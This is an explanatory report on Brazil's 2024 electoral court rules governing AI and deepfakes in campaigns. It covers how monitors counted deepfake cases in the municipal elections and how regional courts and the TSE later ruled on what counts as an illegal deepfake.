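# How Alexandre de Moraes's AI election rules worked in Brazil's 2024 municipal elections

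## The 2024 rules and Moraes's part in them

On 27 February 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) banned deepfakes from election campaigns and required campaigns to label most other images and audio they made with AI. The municipal election of 6 October 2024 was Brazil's first under AI rules, and more than 150 million people in 5,568 municipalities could vote for mayors and councilors, according to the Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Regulating the use of AI for Brazilian elections* (2024). The lab (DFRLab) studies online disinformation and monitored the use of AI in this election.

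Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, was the public face of the rules. He was president of the TSE when it adopted them, and he defended them in the press. But his colleague Cármen Lúcia drafted them, and Moraes had left the TSE by election day.

### Why a court writes campaign rules

Brazil has a separate branch of courts for elections. In a municipal race, a complaint about campaign material goes first to a local electoral judge, who can order the material off the internet and fine those responsible. The losing side can appeal to the regional electoral court (TRE) of its state, and then to the TSE in Brasília. One dispute from Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará, reached the TSE. A local judge fined a candidate for mayor R$15,000 over an AI-manipulated video on TikTok, the regional court overturned the fine, and the TSE restored it, according to the ruling published by Election Judgments.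 The TSE unanimously rejected the candidate's further appeal on 8 May 2026, nineteen months after the first round of voting (TSE, 2026). Because appeals can take this long, the local judge matters most while a campaign is running.

The TSE also writes the detailed rules for each election. Article 105 of the Elections Law of 1997, which Cármen Lúcia quoted in the vote attached to TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024), gives it this power. The court may issue any instructions needed to carry out the law, as long as it first hears the political parties in public and publishes the instructions by 5 March of the election year. It may not restrict rights or create penalties that the law does not contain.

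The court approved twelve resolutions that day, most of them on routine matters such as opinion polls and campaign accounts. AI was different because Congress had passed no law on it for the court to carry out. MundoCoop attributed the court's move to Congress's inertia, and an article in Correio Braziliense (2024) also cited the lack of specific legislation as a reason. AFP's *Brazil seeks to curb AI deepfakes as key elections loom* reported that Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco had introduced a general AI bill and hoped for its approval in April 2024. The Senate passed it in December, two months after the elections. Fakes were already circulating before the elections. AFP described an audio clip in which a mayor's cloned voice insulted the town's teachers, and investigators in two other states were looking into similar cases.

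### Article 9-B: labels, chatbots and avatars

The 2024 resolution amends the court's standing rules on electoral propaganda, the Brazilian legal term for campaign material that seeks to win or deny votes. Article 9-B contains the labeling duty, which applies when someone uses AI to create, replace, omit, merge or superimpose images or sounds in such material, or to change their speed. Whoever is responsible for the material must state, explicitly and prominently, that it is fabricated or manipulated, and must name the technology used.

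Where the notice goes depends on the medium. In audio it comes at the start. A still image needs a label or watermark and a mention in its audio description. Video needs both the opening notice and the label, and print needs a notice on every page or face with AI content.

Adjustments that improve the quality of an image or sound are exempt. So are logos, vignettes (short sequences that open or close a broadcast) and graphic elements of a campaign's visual identity. The last and loosest exemption covers marketing techniques "in customary use" in campaigns. The text gives the example of a composite picture in which candidates and supporters who may never have met seem to have posed together. Judges decide what else counts as customary.

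The duty also does not cover text. The resolution's definition of synthetic content includes it, but Article 9-B concerns only images and sounds, so a campaign can use a chatbot to write a speech without disclosing it. The duty applies only to AI, not to material that someone doctors by hand in an editing program. When the TSE (2026) revised the article for the next general election, it added "or equivalent technology" to the clause on print.

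Campaigns may use chatbots and avatars to talk to voters if they label them, but they may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. If a campaign breaks either rule, the platform must take down the content or service immediately, on its own initiative or by court order. The breach can also lead to an inquiry under Article 9-C, which carries heavier penalties.

### Article 9-C: false content and deepfakes

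Article 9-C contains two bans. The first, in the opening clause, forbids fabricated or manipulated content that spreads "notoriously untrue" or decontextualized facts that could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. It applies to any medium and any technique, but it requires a judge to find both a falsehood and a potential for harm.

Paragraph 1, the deepfake ban, contains neither condition. It forbids using synthetic audio or video to harm or favor a candidacy, "even with authorization", if the material creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person. Under this wording, neither a truthful message nor a label is a defense. Cármen Lúcia meant the ban to be strict. Her slides for the session, TSE's *Instruções para as Eleições 2024* (2024), call it absolute. Courts have since disagreed about what counts as a deepfake.

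Articles 9-B and 9-C are hard to reconcile, partly because of the word "fictitious". Article 9-B allows a campaign to use a labeled avatar, but an avatar that speaks on video seems to fall under Article 9-C's ban on synthetic images and voices of fictitious people. The electoral-law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes, in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, object that the rules treat similar situations inconsistently. They argue that the division between deepfakes and other synthetic content no longer holds, because deepfakes used to start from real footage and generative AI now produces the same result without it. The text of the rules seems to support their objection. If a judge reads paragraph 1 literally, the labeling duty covers little video with people in it and applies mainly to still images, scenery and music.

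Under paragraph 2, a breach of either ban counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and the candidate loses registration or, if already elected, the mandate. A breach also triggers an inquiry under Article 323 of the Electoral Code, which makes it a crime to knowingly spread false facts in a campaign. Article 105 would not have allowed the court to create a new penalty, but abuse of power and misuse of the media are long-standing offenses in Brazilian electoral law. By classing deepfakes under them, the court could threaten its heaviest existing penalty.

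Read literally, paragraph 2 disqualifies a candidate for any deepfake and provides no lesser penalty. Article 9-H gives judges a milder option by confirming that they can impose an ordinary fine under the Elections Law as well as order the content removed. It mentions breaches of Article 9-C but not of 9-B, so it is unclear whether a missing label alone can lead to a fine.

### Articles 9-D and 9-E: platforms

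Article 9-D requires any platform that carries political content to adopt and publish preventive measures against claims that are notoriously untrue or taken seriously out of context and could affect the integrity of the electoral process. These measures include suitable terms of use, working complaint channels, changes to recommendation systems, and an assessment in each election year of the platform's own impact on the vote. A platform may not sell promotion for such content. Once it detects the content or a user reports it, the platform must cut off promotion, monetization and access without waiting for a court order. A court can also order the platform to circulate a correction free of charge to the same audience.

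Under Article 9-E, platforms share civil and administrative liability if they fail to take down certain material immediately during the election period. The list covers:

- anti-democratic acts that the Criminal Code defines as crimes;
- falsehoods that affect the integrity of the electoral process;
- serious threats of violence against electoral court staff, prosecutors or court buildings;
- hate speech;
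- fabricated or manipulated content, including AI content, that does not follow the labeling rules.

Only the last item mentions AI, and liability under it depends on whether the content is correctly labeled. 9-C still bans campaigns from using a correctly labeled deepfake, but going by that last item's wording, the platform would not be liable for leaving it up. DFRLab reports that Google and Meta asked the court to drop their responsibility for what users post, and that the court refused. The court's legal power to impose this liability remained in dispute.

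### A jingle, a photo and a cloned voice

If a candidate for mayor orders a campaign song from a music generator, the song is AI-made audio in electoral propaganda, and Article 9-B requires it to open with a notice that names the tool. A clip of a few seconds might be exempt as a vignette. If the song imitates a well-known singer, the deepfake ban applies instead, and a label does not make the song legal. An invented voice is harder to classify. A strict judge could treat it as the voice of a fictitious person and ban the song outright, though that would make the labeling rule for audio nearly pointless.

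If the same candidate has an assistant brighten a portrait and sharpen the focus, the picture needs no label because these are quality adjustments. If the assistant uses AI to add a cheering crowd behind the candidate, the picture probably needs a label, unless the judge accepts the crowd as a customary montage. If the assistant places a rival next to a known drug trafficker, the opening clause of Article 9-C applies, because the picture spreads a falsehood that could sway the election. The deepfake ban does not apply, because it covers only audio and video.

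If the candidate lost her voice in the last week of the campaign and had a program clone it to read out her real platform, this would be the clearest breach of the three, because it uses synthetic audio of a living person's voice to favor a candidacy. That holds even though she consented and nobody is deceived about what she proposes. Under the text of the rules, she would lose her registration. The unlabeled crowd would lead to removal of the content and perhaps to an inquiry that could also end in loss of registration.

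### Whom the rules bind

DFRLab interprets the rules as aimed at media that campaigns create. It says the rules contain no policy for AI content from people unconnected to a party, candidate or campaign, and do not specify whether anyone will monitor or judge such cases.

The bans in Article 9-C apply to electoral propaganda regardless of who creates it. Article 28 treats posts on private individuals' profiles as lawful electoral propaganda, within limits, so an ordinary supporter can produce it. Article 3-C extends the labeling duty and both bans to political content outside the official campaign, including the pre-campaign months before 16 August 2024. It places the duty on platforms and on the "persons and entities" who create and spread the content. A voter who cloned a candidate's voice to win or deny votes would seem to fall within the rules.

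DFRLab's argument about consequences is stronger. The heaviest penalty is the loss of a registration or mandate, which a private citizen doesn't have. A private citizen who anonymously makes a WhatsApp audio therefore faces only its removal, a fine, or a criminal case if someone can identify them. DFRLab also notes that the resolution has no procedure for finding such material.

It is harder to say how the rules apply to material that is not electoral propaganda, and the judges are split over where the deepfake rule stops. In September 2026 the TSE voted 4–3 not to punish Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, who had shown his party's convention an AI-generated version of his imprisoned father endorsing him for president, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reported.

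### What Moraes did, and what he promised

Moraes started the process that produced the rules. In 2023 he appointed Cármen Lúcia as rapporteur for all the rules of the 2024 election, making her the judge who would prepare the texts and put them to the others. He also set up a working group with staff from her office and his own. She took the draft to a public hearing on 25 January 2024. She reported that the court used 58 of the suggestions on propaganda, accepted 96 in part and turned down 243. Moraes presided over the vote on 27 February. The only dissent, from Floriano de Azevedo Marques, concerned a ban on buying advertisements triggered by searches for a rival's name, not AI.

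On 12 March, Moraes signed the order that created the CIEDDE, a center against disinformation meant to bring together the electoral courts, public bodies and platforms (TSE, 2024). His management report, *Relatório de Gestão 2022-2024* (TSE, 2024), describes the AI rules as unprecedented and promises a real-time link between the center and the 27 regional courts.

Moraes's presidency of the TSE ended on 2 June 2024 and Cármen Lúcia's began the next day, according to the court's official register, *Rol de Responsáveis do Exercício* (2024). He also left his seat on the court, which Justice André Mendonça was to take, according to O Mundo Diplomático's *Cármen Lúcia é eleita presidente do TSE; posse será em junho* (2024). Moraes had been gone for more than ten weeks when the official campaign opened on 16 August, so he had no vote in the TSE's rulings on the campaign.

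Moraes made his predictions in the weeks around the vote on the rules. The day after the vote, he warned that candidates who "use artificial intelligence negatively to harm their opponents" would lose their registration or, once elected, their mandate, according to Grattan's Reuters report, *Brazil Justice Moraes warns political candidates not to use AI against opponents*. The rule was broader than his warning, since it also forbids a flattering deepfake that its subject has approved. He also said the new resolutions would let the court combat the distortion that AI brings to campaigns, according to JURIST's *Brazil electoral authority warns against employing artificial intelligence in electoral campaigning*. AFP reported that he called the rules some of "the most modern standards in the world" and warned that deepfakes could "change the result of the elections".

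There is no good way to test the claim that the rules are modern. The threat to revoke registrations and mandates is easier to test, by checking whether the courts removed candidates over deepfakes. Judging whether the rules let the court combat distortion, and whether deepfakes were ever common enough to change results, first requires knowing how many circulated in 2024.

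## What monitors counted, and whether the ban deterred deepfakes

Nobody knows how many deepfakes circulated during the 2024 campaign. The court published no count. Its official evaluation of the vote, TSE's *Eleições 2024* (2024), lists 706 complaints about electoral disinformation to a court hotline in the first round, but does not break out how many involved AI. The evidence comes from three groups outside the court, and each used a different search method.

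### DFRLab's 78 cases

DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* describes the broadest search, which ran from 1 May to the runoff on 27 October. The lab searched for people talking about deepfakes because it reasoned that no reliable method exists for finding synthetic content across platforms, and that people who make deepfakes to deceive do not announce them. It looked for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence" in Portuguese, with variant spellings, on websites, blogs and X, and in posts and political ads on Facebook and Instagram. It also analyzed messages from 290 public WhatsApp groups about politics and followed 815 official profiles of mayoral candidates in the state capitals.

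The lab found 78 "confirmed or alleged" cases in 67 cities. São Paulo had eight, so nearly every other city had just one. Sixty-five cases involved candidates for mayor, nine candidates for council and four candidates for deputy mayor. Video was the most common format, with 48 cases, followed by audio with 17 and still images with six. The lab could not establish the format of the other seven.

WhatsApp was the main channel, with 25 cases. Instagram had 13, TikTok three, X two and YouTube one. The other 34 cases have no platform listed in the published breakdown. X may have had few cases partly because Brazil temporarily banned it during the campaign.

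DFRLab sorted most of the cases by tactic:

| Tactic | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accusing a candidate of a crime or misconduct | 27 | Audio in which a candidate for mayor of Ribeirão Pires seems to admit tampering with a poll |
| Impersonating journalists or news programs | 10 | The news anchor William Bonner praising a candidate for council in João Pessoa |
| Misleading voters about the vote or campaign events | 8 | A candidate in Monsenhor Gil seeming to give wrong instructions for voting |
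| Satire and humor | 8 | A candidate for council in Baependi putting his own face into a popular meme |
| Sexual deepfakes | 5 | Fake nudes of women candidates in four cities |
| Using President Lula or former president Jair Bolsonaro | 4 | Bolsonaro endorsing a candidate in São Paulo whom he did not support |

The remaining cases are one scam and about 15 whose original material the lab could not obtain.

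The method counts a case only after someone has publicly called it a deepfake or AI, which is a serious weakness. If a supporter in a small town clones the mayor's voice and the clip passes through family WhatsApp groups where everyone believes it, nobody writes the word "deepfake" and the search finds nothing. The count can also include real recordings, because a leaked recording that the candidate dismisses as AI is added as an alleged case. The figure of 78 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum, and the most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing from it.

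False deepfake accusations were a problem in 2024. DFRLab found several items that people, including judges, called deepfakes even though they had been edited without AI. One was a montage in Gravataí that showed two candidates as clowns. The lab does not say how many of the 78 were like this.

Of the 78 cases, 49 (63 percent) had reached the authorities and led to investigations or legal action. The share for deepfakes in general is probably lower, because court complaints produce the kind of news stories that the search picks up. Coverage of small towns was also limited. The 815 profiles all belonged to candidates in state capitals, so the lab learned of a fake in a town of 10,000 people mainly if a news site or a social media user wrote about it.

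### The observatory and the TikTok sample

The second group was an observatory run by Aláfia Lab, a research laboratory in Salvador, with its news project Desinformante and the digital-rights organization Data Privacy Brasil. It collected cases from platforms, the press and fact-checkers between 16 August and 31 October. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024), the massive use of AI that many had expected did not happen. The observatory found isolated cases, most of them with little repercussion, and noted that voters sometimes used AI more intensely than the official campaigns did. The report gives no total number of cases and no overall figures for views or shares, so "little repercussion" is the judgment of people who followed the campaign closely, not a measurement.

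Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, an election observation group, looked only at TikTok. Its coordinator, Ana Claudia Santano, explains in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* that Meta had announced it would close CrowdTangle, the tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. From 4 September to 28 October, the team followed 975 TikTok accounts of candidates, influencers and news outlets. It also searched the platform for terms such as "deepfakes" combined with "elections", and checked what it found with a free detection program.

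The final sample was 20 videos suspected of using AI. Most were humor or satire, and Santano judged that none had a wide impact. She classes all of them as "electorally indifferent", a term from Brazilian case law for political expression that does not concern the electoral courts, but says such videos can still break other laws. Some invented a romance between Tabata Amaral and Pablo Marçal, two candidates for mayor of São Paulo, and Santano thinks these could amount to political violence against women, a crime under the Electoral Code.

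TikTok was an odd place to look for deceptive fakes, because DFRLab traced only three of its cases there and 25 to WhatsApp. Santano's results are weak evidence of what people sent each other privately. She suggests that nothing may have spread widely because municipal races are local.

Still, the three groups agree that deceptive AI was rarer in this election than many had feared. DFRLab sounds more alarmed, writing that deepfakes "proliferated", but its numbers fit the observatory's description reasonably well. Even if the true number of cases were ten times DFRLab's figure and every case occurred in a different municipality, about six in seven municipalities would have had none.

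The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the findings are not independent. DFRLab and the observatory drew on much of the same press coverage and describe several of the same fakes, and Santano's team partnered with the observatory. Election observers from Parlasur, the parliament of the Mercosur trade bloc, also found that AI was rarely used to create fake news, but they cite the observatory's report as support. None of these monitors could see private WhatsApp chats.

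### Sexual deepfakes of women candidates

DFRLab identified five female candidates shown in fake nude or sexual images, two in São Paulo and one each in Rio de Janeiro, Bauru and Taubaté. The observatory counted at least five cases in the same cities. Tabata Amaral took legal action in early September after someone put her face on pictures of an adult actress. On 7 September an X account posted two fake images of her, one in a swimsuit and one with bunny ears, and the post drew 2,200 likes. Fake nudes of Amaral and her rival Marina Helena also appeared on an adult site and in messaging apps. The fact-checking agency Lupa found the original pictures used to make the nudes, according to a presentation by Data Privacy Brasil.

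These cases clearly caused harm, but the deepfake ban fits them badly because the two images on X were stills. The remaining option is the opening clause of Article 9-C, but it requires a falsehood, and a picture can humiliate a candidate without asserting anything a court would call a fact. *Deepfakes contra candidatas nas eleições* (Azevedo, 2025) treats such fakes as a continuation of political violence against women, which seems to describe the harm better than electoral disinformation does.

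### Marçal's post and Reis's dance

Data Privacy Brasil reports that Pablo Marçal posted a deepfake on X as campaign material in the first weeks of the campaign. He did not disclose that it was AI, though a label would not have made it legal. Marçal was also the subject of fakes. A TikTok video showed an AI-generated Bolsonaro asking supporters to vote for Marçal, although the real Bolsonaro backed another candidate. Another fake, which circulated on WhatsApp, showed Marçal and Amaral hugging during a televised debate.

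Bruno Reis, the mayor of Salvador, posted two videos within a week in September while running for reelection. Both show his face on the body of a man dancing to the campaign jingle. The videos are obviously not real footage, and they make no claims. They were labeled "made with AI" on Instagram but had no label on TikTok. Read literally, the ban covers these videos just as it would a fake video of a rival confessing, so Reis, who won, could have lost his mandate. Neither DFRLab nor the observatory mentions any punishment. The observatory lists the videos as a "curious case" that complicates the idea that deepfakes are necessarily harmful.

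### The Fernandes audio

André Fernandes faced Evandro Leitão in the runoff for mayor of Fortaleza. Before the vote, an audio clip spread on WhatsApp in which a voice like Fernandes's says he is afraid he has fallen behind and talks of "pouring money into the hands of pastors and community leaders" by the end of the second round. Fernandes called the clip a deepfake, accused Leitão of making it and said he had gone to the Federal Police.

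Comprova, a fact-checking project, asked experts to examine the clip. One found irregularities in rhythm and intonation, among other signs that somebody might have generated, edited or imitated the voice. Another concluded that the voice was Fernandes's own. AI-detection websites also gave conflicting results. DFRLab reported that, by the end of November 2024, Fernandes had produced no evidence that the audio was false.

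Either a forgery hurt an innocent candidate in the last days of a runoff, or a candidate escaped the consequences of a real recording by blaming AI. Researchers call the second possibility the liar's dividend. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more easily deny real evidence. A similar dispute arose in Palmas, where a candidate aired on television an audio clip of his opponent apparently insulting an employee, and she said it was AI-generated. DFRLab's count includes alleged deepfakes whether or not the allegation is true, but a judge who cannot tell whether a recording is synthetic cannot apply a rule about synthetic recordings.

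### How candidates labeled their AI

Campaigns mostly used AI for mundane things. The observatory found many AI-made jingles, especially from council candidates, who could get a song with their name and a few proposals in any style from rock to forró. In the last week before the vote, candidates also used AI voices to narrate videos. Amaral had a chatbot called Rita that answered questions on WhatsApp, and Bruno Engler, a candidate for mayor of Belo Horizonte, launched a similar one. The rules allow all of this if the campaign labels it properly.

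The fact-checking organization Aos Fatos, whose article Data Privacy Brasil cites, found that candidates flagged AI in their advertising but did not follow the TSE's standard. A campaign could break the rule even if it tried in good faith to be open. Reis's Instagram label, "made with AI," told viewers what they were looking at but did not name the technology, which Article 9-B requires along with a notice at the start of a video.

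Reis's videos had a label on Instagram but not on the other platform, although the legal duty was the same on both. The difference may come from the platforms' own labeling tools. If so, the label on Instagram is weak evidence that the TSE's rule changed his behavior.

None of the three groups measured how much AI material carried no label. Doing so would be hard because an unlabeled AI jingle sounds much like any other cheaply made jingle.

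### Did the ban deter anyone?

After the first round, Cármen Lúcia said that the low use of AI to manipulate information had been a surprise and that the TSE's resolutions had worked to curb abuses, according to Correio Braziliense's *De olho nos crimes eleitorais* (2024). She still wanted AI and the platforms to be regulated. After the runoff she praised a calm election, and *‘Clima de tranquilidade’, diz Cármen Lúcia* (Cavalcante, 2024) reports no comment from her on AI. Santano also says the prevalence of satire in her sample confirms the rules' "initial efficacy". Her sample of 20 TikTok videos does not show this, because it would look the same if the rules had had no effect.

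A better argument for deterrence is that campaigns and voters used AI differently. Moraes's early threat of disqualification, which Grattan reported, could deter only candidates, whose rivals had reason to watch for breaches and go to court. If the threat worked, official campaigns should have kept mostly to permitted uses, while deceptive fakes came from people with no candidacy to lose. The observatory's findings roughly fit this pattern. Campaigns mainly made jingles, narrations and chatbots, while voters made the fake hug and a video that showed another São Paulo candidate, José Luiz Datena, attacking a colleague.

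But the same pattern could have arisen without the ban. A campaign caught faking a rival's voice would lose votes and face a lawsuit under older laws, so a careful candidate would leave such fakes to anonymous supporters anyway. Marçal and Reis were not careful, and neither were three others. The candidate in Baependi posted his meme under his own name, and candidates in Itapecuru Mirim and João Pessoa shared videos in which a fake William Bonner promoted them. These people either did not know the rule or did not believe they would be punished.

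The ban took effect in every municipality at once, so there is no comparison group that could settle whether it deterred deepfakes. There is no usable baseline from before the ban either, because DFRLab began monitoring two months after the court adopted the rules. DFRLab did come across six cases from December 2023 to April 2024, but only in passing.

According to the observatory, most false news in the campaign did not involve AI, and the most damaging fake of the first round was a manipulated image that relied little on it. The observatory does not name the case, but its description fits the forged medical report that Marçal posted two days before the vote, which purported to show that his rival Guilherme Boulos had used cocaine. A report like that can be forged with a letterhead and a false signature, so even if the ban deterred some campaigns from using deepfakes, they may have deceived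 voters in other ways.

Later events also count against a strong deterrent effect. Fake content made with AI more than tripled in Brazil from 2024 to 2025, according to a Lupa study covered in Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). In August 2026, while the deepfake ban was still total, AI was already common in that year's campaign, from jingles to videos of people saying things they never said, according to Waldick Júnior's *Inteligência Artificial domina a campanha e representa risco para a eleição* (2026). Bortolon's *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok* (2026) reported that AI-generated "voters" who declared their choice for president had 7.4 million views on TikTok. Court decisions about deepfakes rose 356 percent in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356%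 em 2026*.

The comparison with 2026 is imperfect. A presidential race has higher stakes than a municipal one, and the number of decisions depends on how often people sue as well as on how many fakes there are. The TSE's new president, Kassio Nunes Marques, had also signaled that he wanted to loosen the ban, which may have weakened its deterrent effect. Still, if the ban was the main reason deepfakes were rare in 2024, it should have limited them more in 2026. It seems more likely that most campaigns didn't use deepfakes in 2024 because the tools were not yet good or familiar enough, and that the threat of disqualification made some official campaigns more cautious.

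By June 2026 Cármen Lúcia was more worried. She warned that AI could compromise the freedom of the vote, according to Imirante's *Cármen Lúcia alerta que inteligência artificial pode comprometer liberdade do voto* (2026). Bahia Notícias' *Inteligência Artificial ameaça liberdade do voto e impõe desafios inéditos* said one of the courts' greatest obstacles was that synthetic content moves faster than institutions respond. No public verdict by Moraes on how the rules worked in 2024 has come to light, but in July 2026 he and Nunes Marques disagreed about the AI video of Bolsonaro at his party's convention, according to Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026).

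## How courts ruled on deepfakes and labels

Brazil's regional courts disagreed in 2024 about what counts as a deepfake, and the TSE later gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. In May 2026, it held that the deepfake ban applies whether or not a video could mislead anyone. Less than four months later, it adopted a definition that requires a deepfake to be realistic.

### What the studies of decisions cover

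The most detailed study of the early rulings comes from IDP, a teaching and research institute in Brasília. Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024), in *Construindo Consensos*, searched two legal databases for regional court decisions that used the word "deepfake" or "deep fake". Their search ended on 19 September 2024 and found 57 decisions. They examined all but one, which was under seal.

Fifty-one of the decisions concerned pre-campaign material, and only two concerned material from the official campaign. The study therefore offers little evidence about the weeks when most people were paying attention. It also leaves out orders by local judges that nobody appealed. In 14 decisions, the courts held that the material was not electoral and so fell outside their jurisdiction.

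Some decisions have little to do with deepfakes. In a case from Salgueiro, in Pernambuco, a party accused an opponent of using one, but the court ruled only on hashtags such as "#mentiroso" (liar). Just 22 decisions relied on the articles that the 2024 resolution had added or rewritten.

Local judges began the official campaign with little guidance and no examples from the TSE, the court that had written the AI rules. Article 9-G requires the TSE to put certain of its own removal decisions in a public repository, but the repository's page on AI was empty when Caballero and colleagues checked it on 12 August, four days before the campaign began. Few municipal disputes could have reached the TSE by then, so the empty page doesn't prove neglect.

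The observatory run by Aláfia Lab and its partners reviewed 60 decisions from a period that IDP mostly missed, 16 August to 7 October, the day after the first round. The two collections overlap in time, so their counts cannot be added to get a total.

A third study, Leite and Azeredo's *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024* (2025), appeared in the TSE's own journal. They reviewed regional rulings from 2024 and concluded that the resolution gave judges an important legal basis for stopping false or offensive AI content. That is probably true of some cases, but their study is qualitative, so it cannot show how often judges would have reached the same result under older law.

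### Barbie's boyfriend and a dead grandfather

Before the official campaign, Tabata Amaral posted a scene from the film *Barbie* with the face of São Paulo's mayor, Ricardo Nunes, in place of Ryan Gosling's as Ken. Nunes's party asked the courts to remove it. The regional court of São Paulo unanimously refused in July 2024. The video did not ask anyone to vote for or against a candidate, so the court treated it as political criticism outside the deepfake ban. The court also held that a deepfake must make it hard to tell reality from manipulation, and said no voter could believe this scene was real.

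The result seems sensible, but the reasoning does not fit the rules well. Article 3-A allows a fine for pre-campaign material that uses a method banned during the campaign, even if the material doesn't ask for votes. Article 9-C does not require a deepfake to be convincing.

The regional court of Minas Gerais applied the ban on deepfakes literally. In Uberlândia, a candidate for deputy mayor posted an AI video in which his late grandfather, who had been mayor four times, hugs him. The post marked the grandfather's birthday and stated that the video was made with AI. In August 2024 the court ordered the candidate to take it down or face a fine. It held that the ban was total and applied whether or not the video misled voters. In September the same court ruled that a deepfake is banned even if it contains no request for votes, deceives no one, is not meant to unbalance the race, and discloses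 the use of AI.

The regional court of Pernambuco took a position between these two. It upheld a fine over a video edited to make it seem that a prospective candidate for mayor had been booed in the state's Legislative Assembly. The court called the video a deepfake, but also stressed that the booing was false and could harm the balance of the race. It established the manipulation by comparing the video with the original. That method would not have helped with the disputed Fernandes audio in Fortaleza, because nobody produced an original.

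Two other courts agreed with the São Paulo court that a deepfake has to look authentic. In Bela Vista, a councilor used a synthetic voice to narrate a video mocking the town's potholes, and the regional court of Mato Grosso do Sul held that using text-to-speech does not by itself make a video a deepfake.

The other case was from Gravataí, in Rio Grande do Sul, where someone made a picture showing two prospective candidates as the clown duo Patati Patatá. The picture was first removed as a deepfake. In September 2024 the regional court held that it was not one, because it was a crude montage, made without AI, that could not fool voters. The court could have ruled more simply that the deepfake ban did not apply to a still image, since it covers only audio and video.

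Caballero and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the question of whether the deepfake ban in paragraph 1 of Article 9-C also requires the potential for harm that the article's opening clause does. If paragraph 1 is only a special case of the opening clause, the São Paulo court was right to ask whether anyone could be deceived, but if it stands alone, the Minas Gerais court was right. Caballero and colleagues hoped the TSE would soon settle the question.

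### WhatsApp groups and anonymous authors

Courts also disagreed about how many people must see a deepfake before it becomes illegal. In 21 of the decisions in the IDP study, courts considered whether the material could go viral, although paragraph 1 does not make this a condition.

In Santa Catarina, somebody used AI to make a video in which a candidate appeared to say damaging things they had not said. The regional court accepted that the video was false but imposed no penalty, because it had circulated in a private WhatsApp group. The regional court of Goiás rejected a complaint about a group with 108 members in Rio Verde, a city of more than 150,000 voters. In Pernambuco, by contrast, the court punished people who had shared a misleadingly cut video in groups with 308 members in total. Campaigns could not tell from these rulings when sharing something in a group would be punished.

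In June 2026 the TSE upheld the acquittal of two voters in a case from Várzea Grande over a message attacking the city's elected mayor, according to its bulletin (TSE (2026)). The regional court had held that a message in a private group is not in itself negative propaganda, even if the group has many members. The bulletin does not mention AI. But if judges apply the same principle to deepfakes, the ban will often not apply on WhatsApp, the platform to which DFRLab traced the most cases.

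A complaint about irregular propaganda must also include evidence of who made the material or that the candidate who benefits knew about it. The regional court of Paraná rejected an appeal over a deepfake in a closed WhatsApp group because screenshots did not reliably identify who posted it.

This may help explain why Caballero and colleagues found no rulings on sexual deepfakes in the regional court decisions they collected, although the press had reported several cases. They also suggest that investigations were slow and that some women feared a complaint would bring more abuse.

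### Missing labels

Rulings based only on the labeling duty are harder to find. In Teresina, the capital of Piauí, a court suspended a campaign program over an AI-made song that had no label. Article 9-B was written for cases like this. The suspension was a mild penalty because the campaign could fix the problem by adding a notice.

Pernambuco's court cited the same article in the case of the misleadingly cut video. Someone had trimmed a would-be councilor's speech so that criticism of the current mayor seemed aimed at her predecessor. The labeling duty applies only to AI, which isn't needed for ordinary cutting. A label also would not have corrected the false impression.

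Leite and Azeredo doubt that labels can do much against disinformation, because people online already see countless warnings. The label on the Uberlândia video was accurate and prominent enough for the court to mention, but the court removed the video anyway. That ruling also gives candidates no reason to label a video of a person, since labeling it discloses the use of AI without protecting it from removal.

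### May 2026: the ban is "objective"

Single judges issued the TSE's first rulings on the question. In 2025 Justice André Mendonça upheld a fine over a video in which Donald Trump seemed to endorse a local candidate in the state of São Paulo. Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques upheld another fine in a case from Pernambuco.

The clearest ruling concerned Evandro Leitão, who won the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza. His opponent, André Fernandes, complained about a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo say "Closed with Leitão", a literal English translation of Brazilian slang for being on someone's side. A local judge imposed a fine. The regional court of Ceará overturned it, finding that the video could neither help nor harm a candidacy, but a single TSE judge restored the fine, and Leitão appealed to the full court.

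Leitão's lawyers made the arguments that had worked in São Paulo. They said that the video was plainly a joke with crude editing, and that regional courts required a deepfake to look real. They also cited a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that protects satirical and exaggerated speech in elections, for which Moraes wrote the lead opinion.

The TSE rejected the appeal. Its ruling, *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), held that altering digital content for electoral purposes breaks the rule even without proof that it could mislead voters, because the ban has an "objective nature". Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, who wrote the opinion, summarized the satire argument but did not answer it. All seven judges agreed, including Cármen Lúcia, who had drafted the rule, and Kassio Nunes Marques, who would soon replace her as the court's president.

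This settled the dispute in favor of Minas Gerais. By the same reasoning, the Ken video would probably have been illegal if Amaral had posted it during the campaign.

### September 2026: a deepfake must look real

On 1 September 2026 the TSE considered the definition again. It voted four to three against issuing an urgent order against the AI video of Jair Bolsonaro endorsing his son at their party's convention. The federation of parties that includes President Lula's Workers' Party had requested the order.

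It also adopted a general definition. The headline of Correio do Povo's *TSE define três critérios para definir o que é deepfake ilícito* counts three criteria, and the definition quoted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution can be divided in the same way:

- someone has produced or manipulated the content with AI or equivalent technology;
- the content has a certain degree of realism;
- it creates, reproduces or alters the image, voice or speech of a living, dead or fictional person.

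The new criterion is the second, which Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) describes as enough realism to simulate a genuine recording. Legal journalist Kalleo Coura writes in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (2026) that the majority required both realism and verisimilitude.

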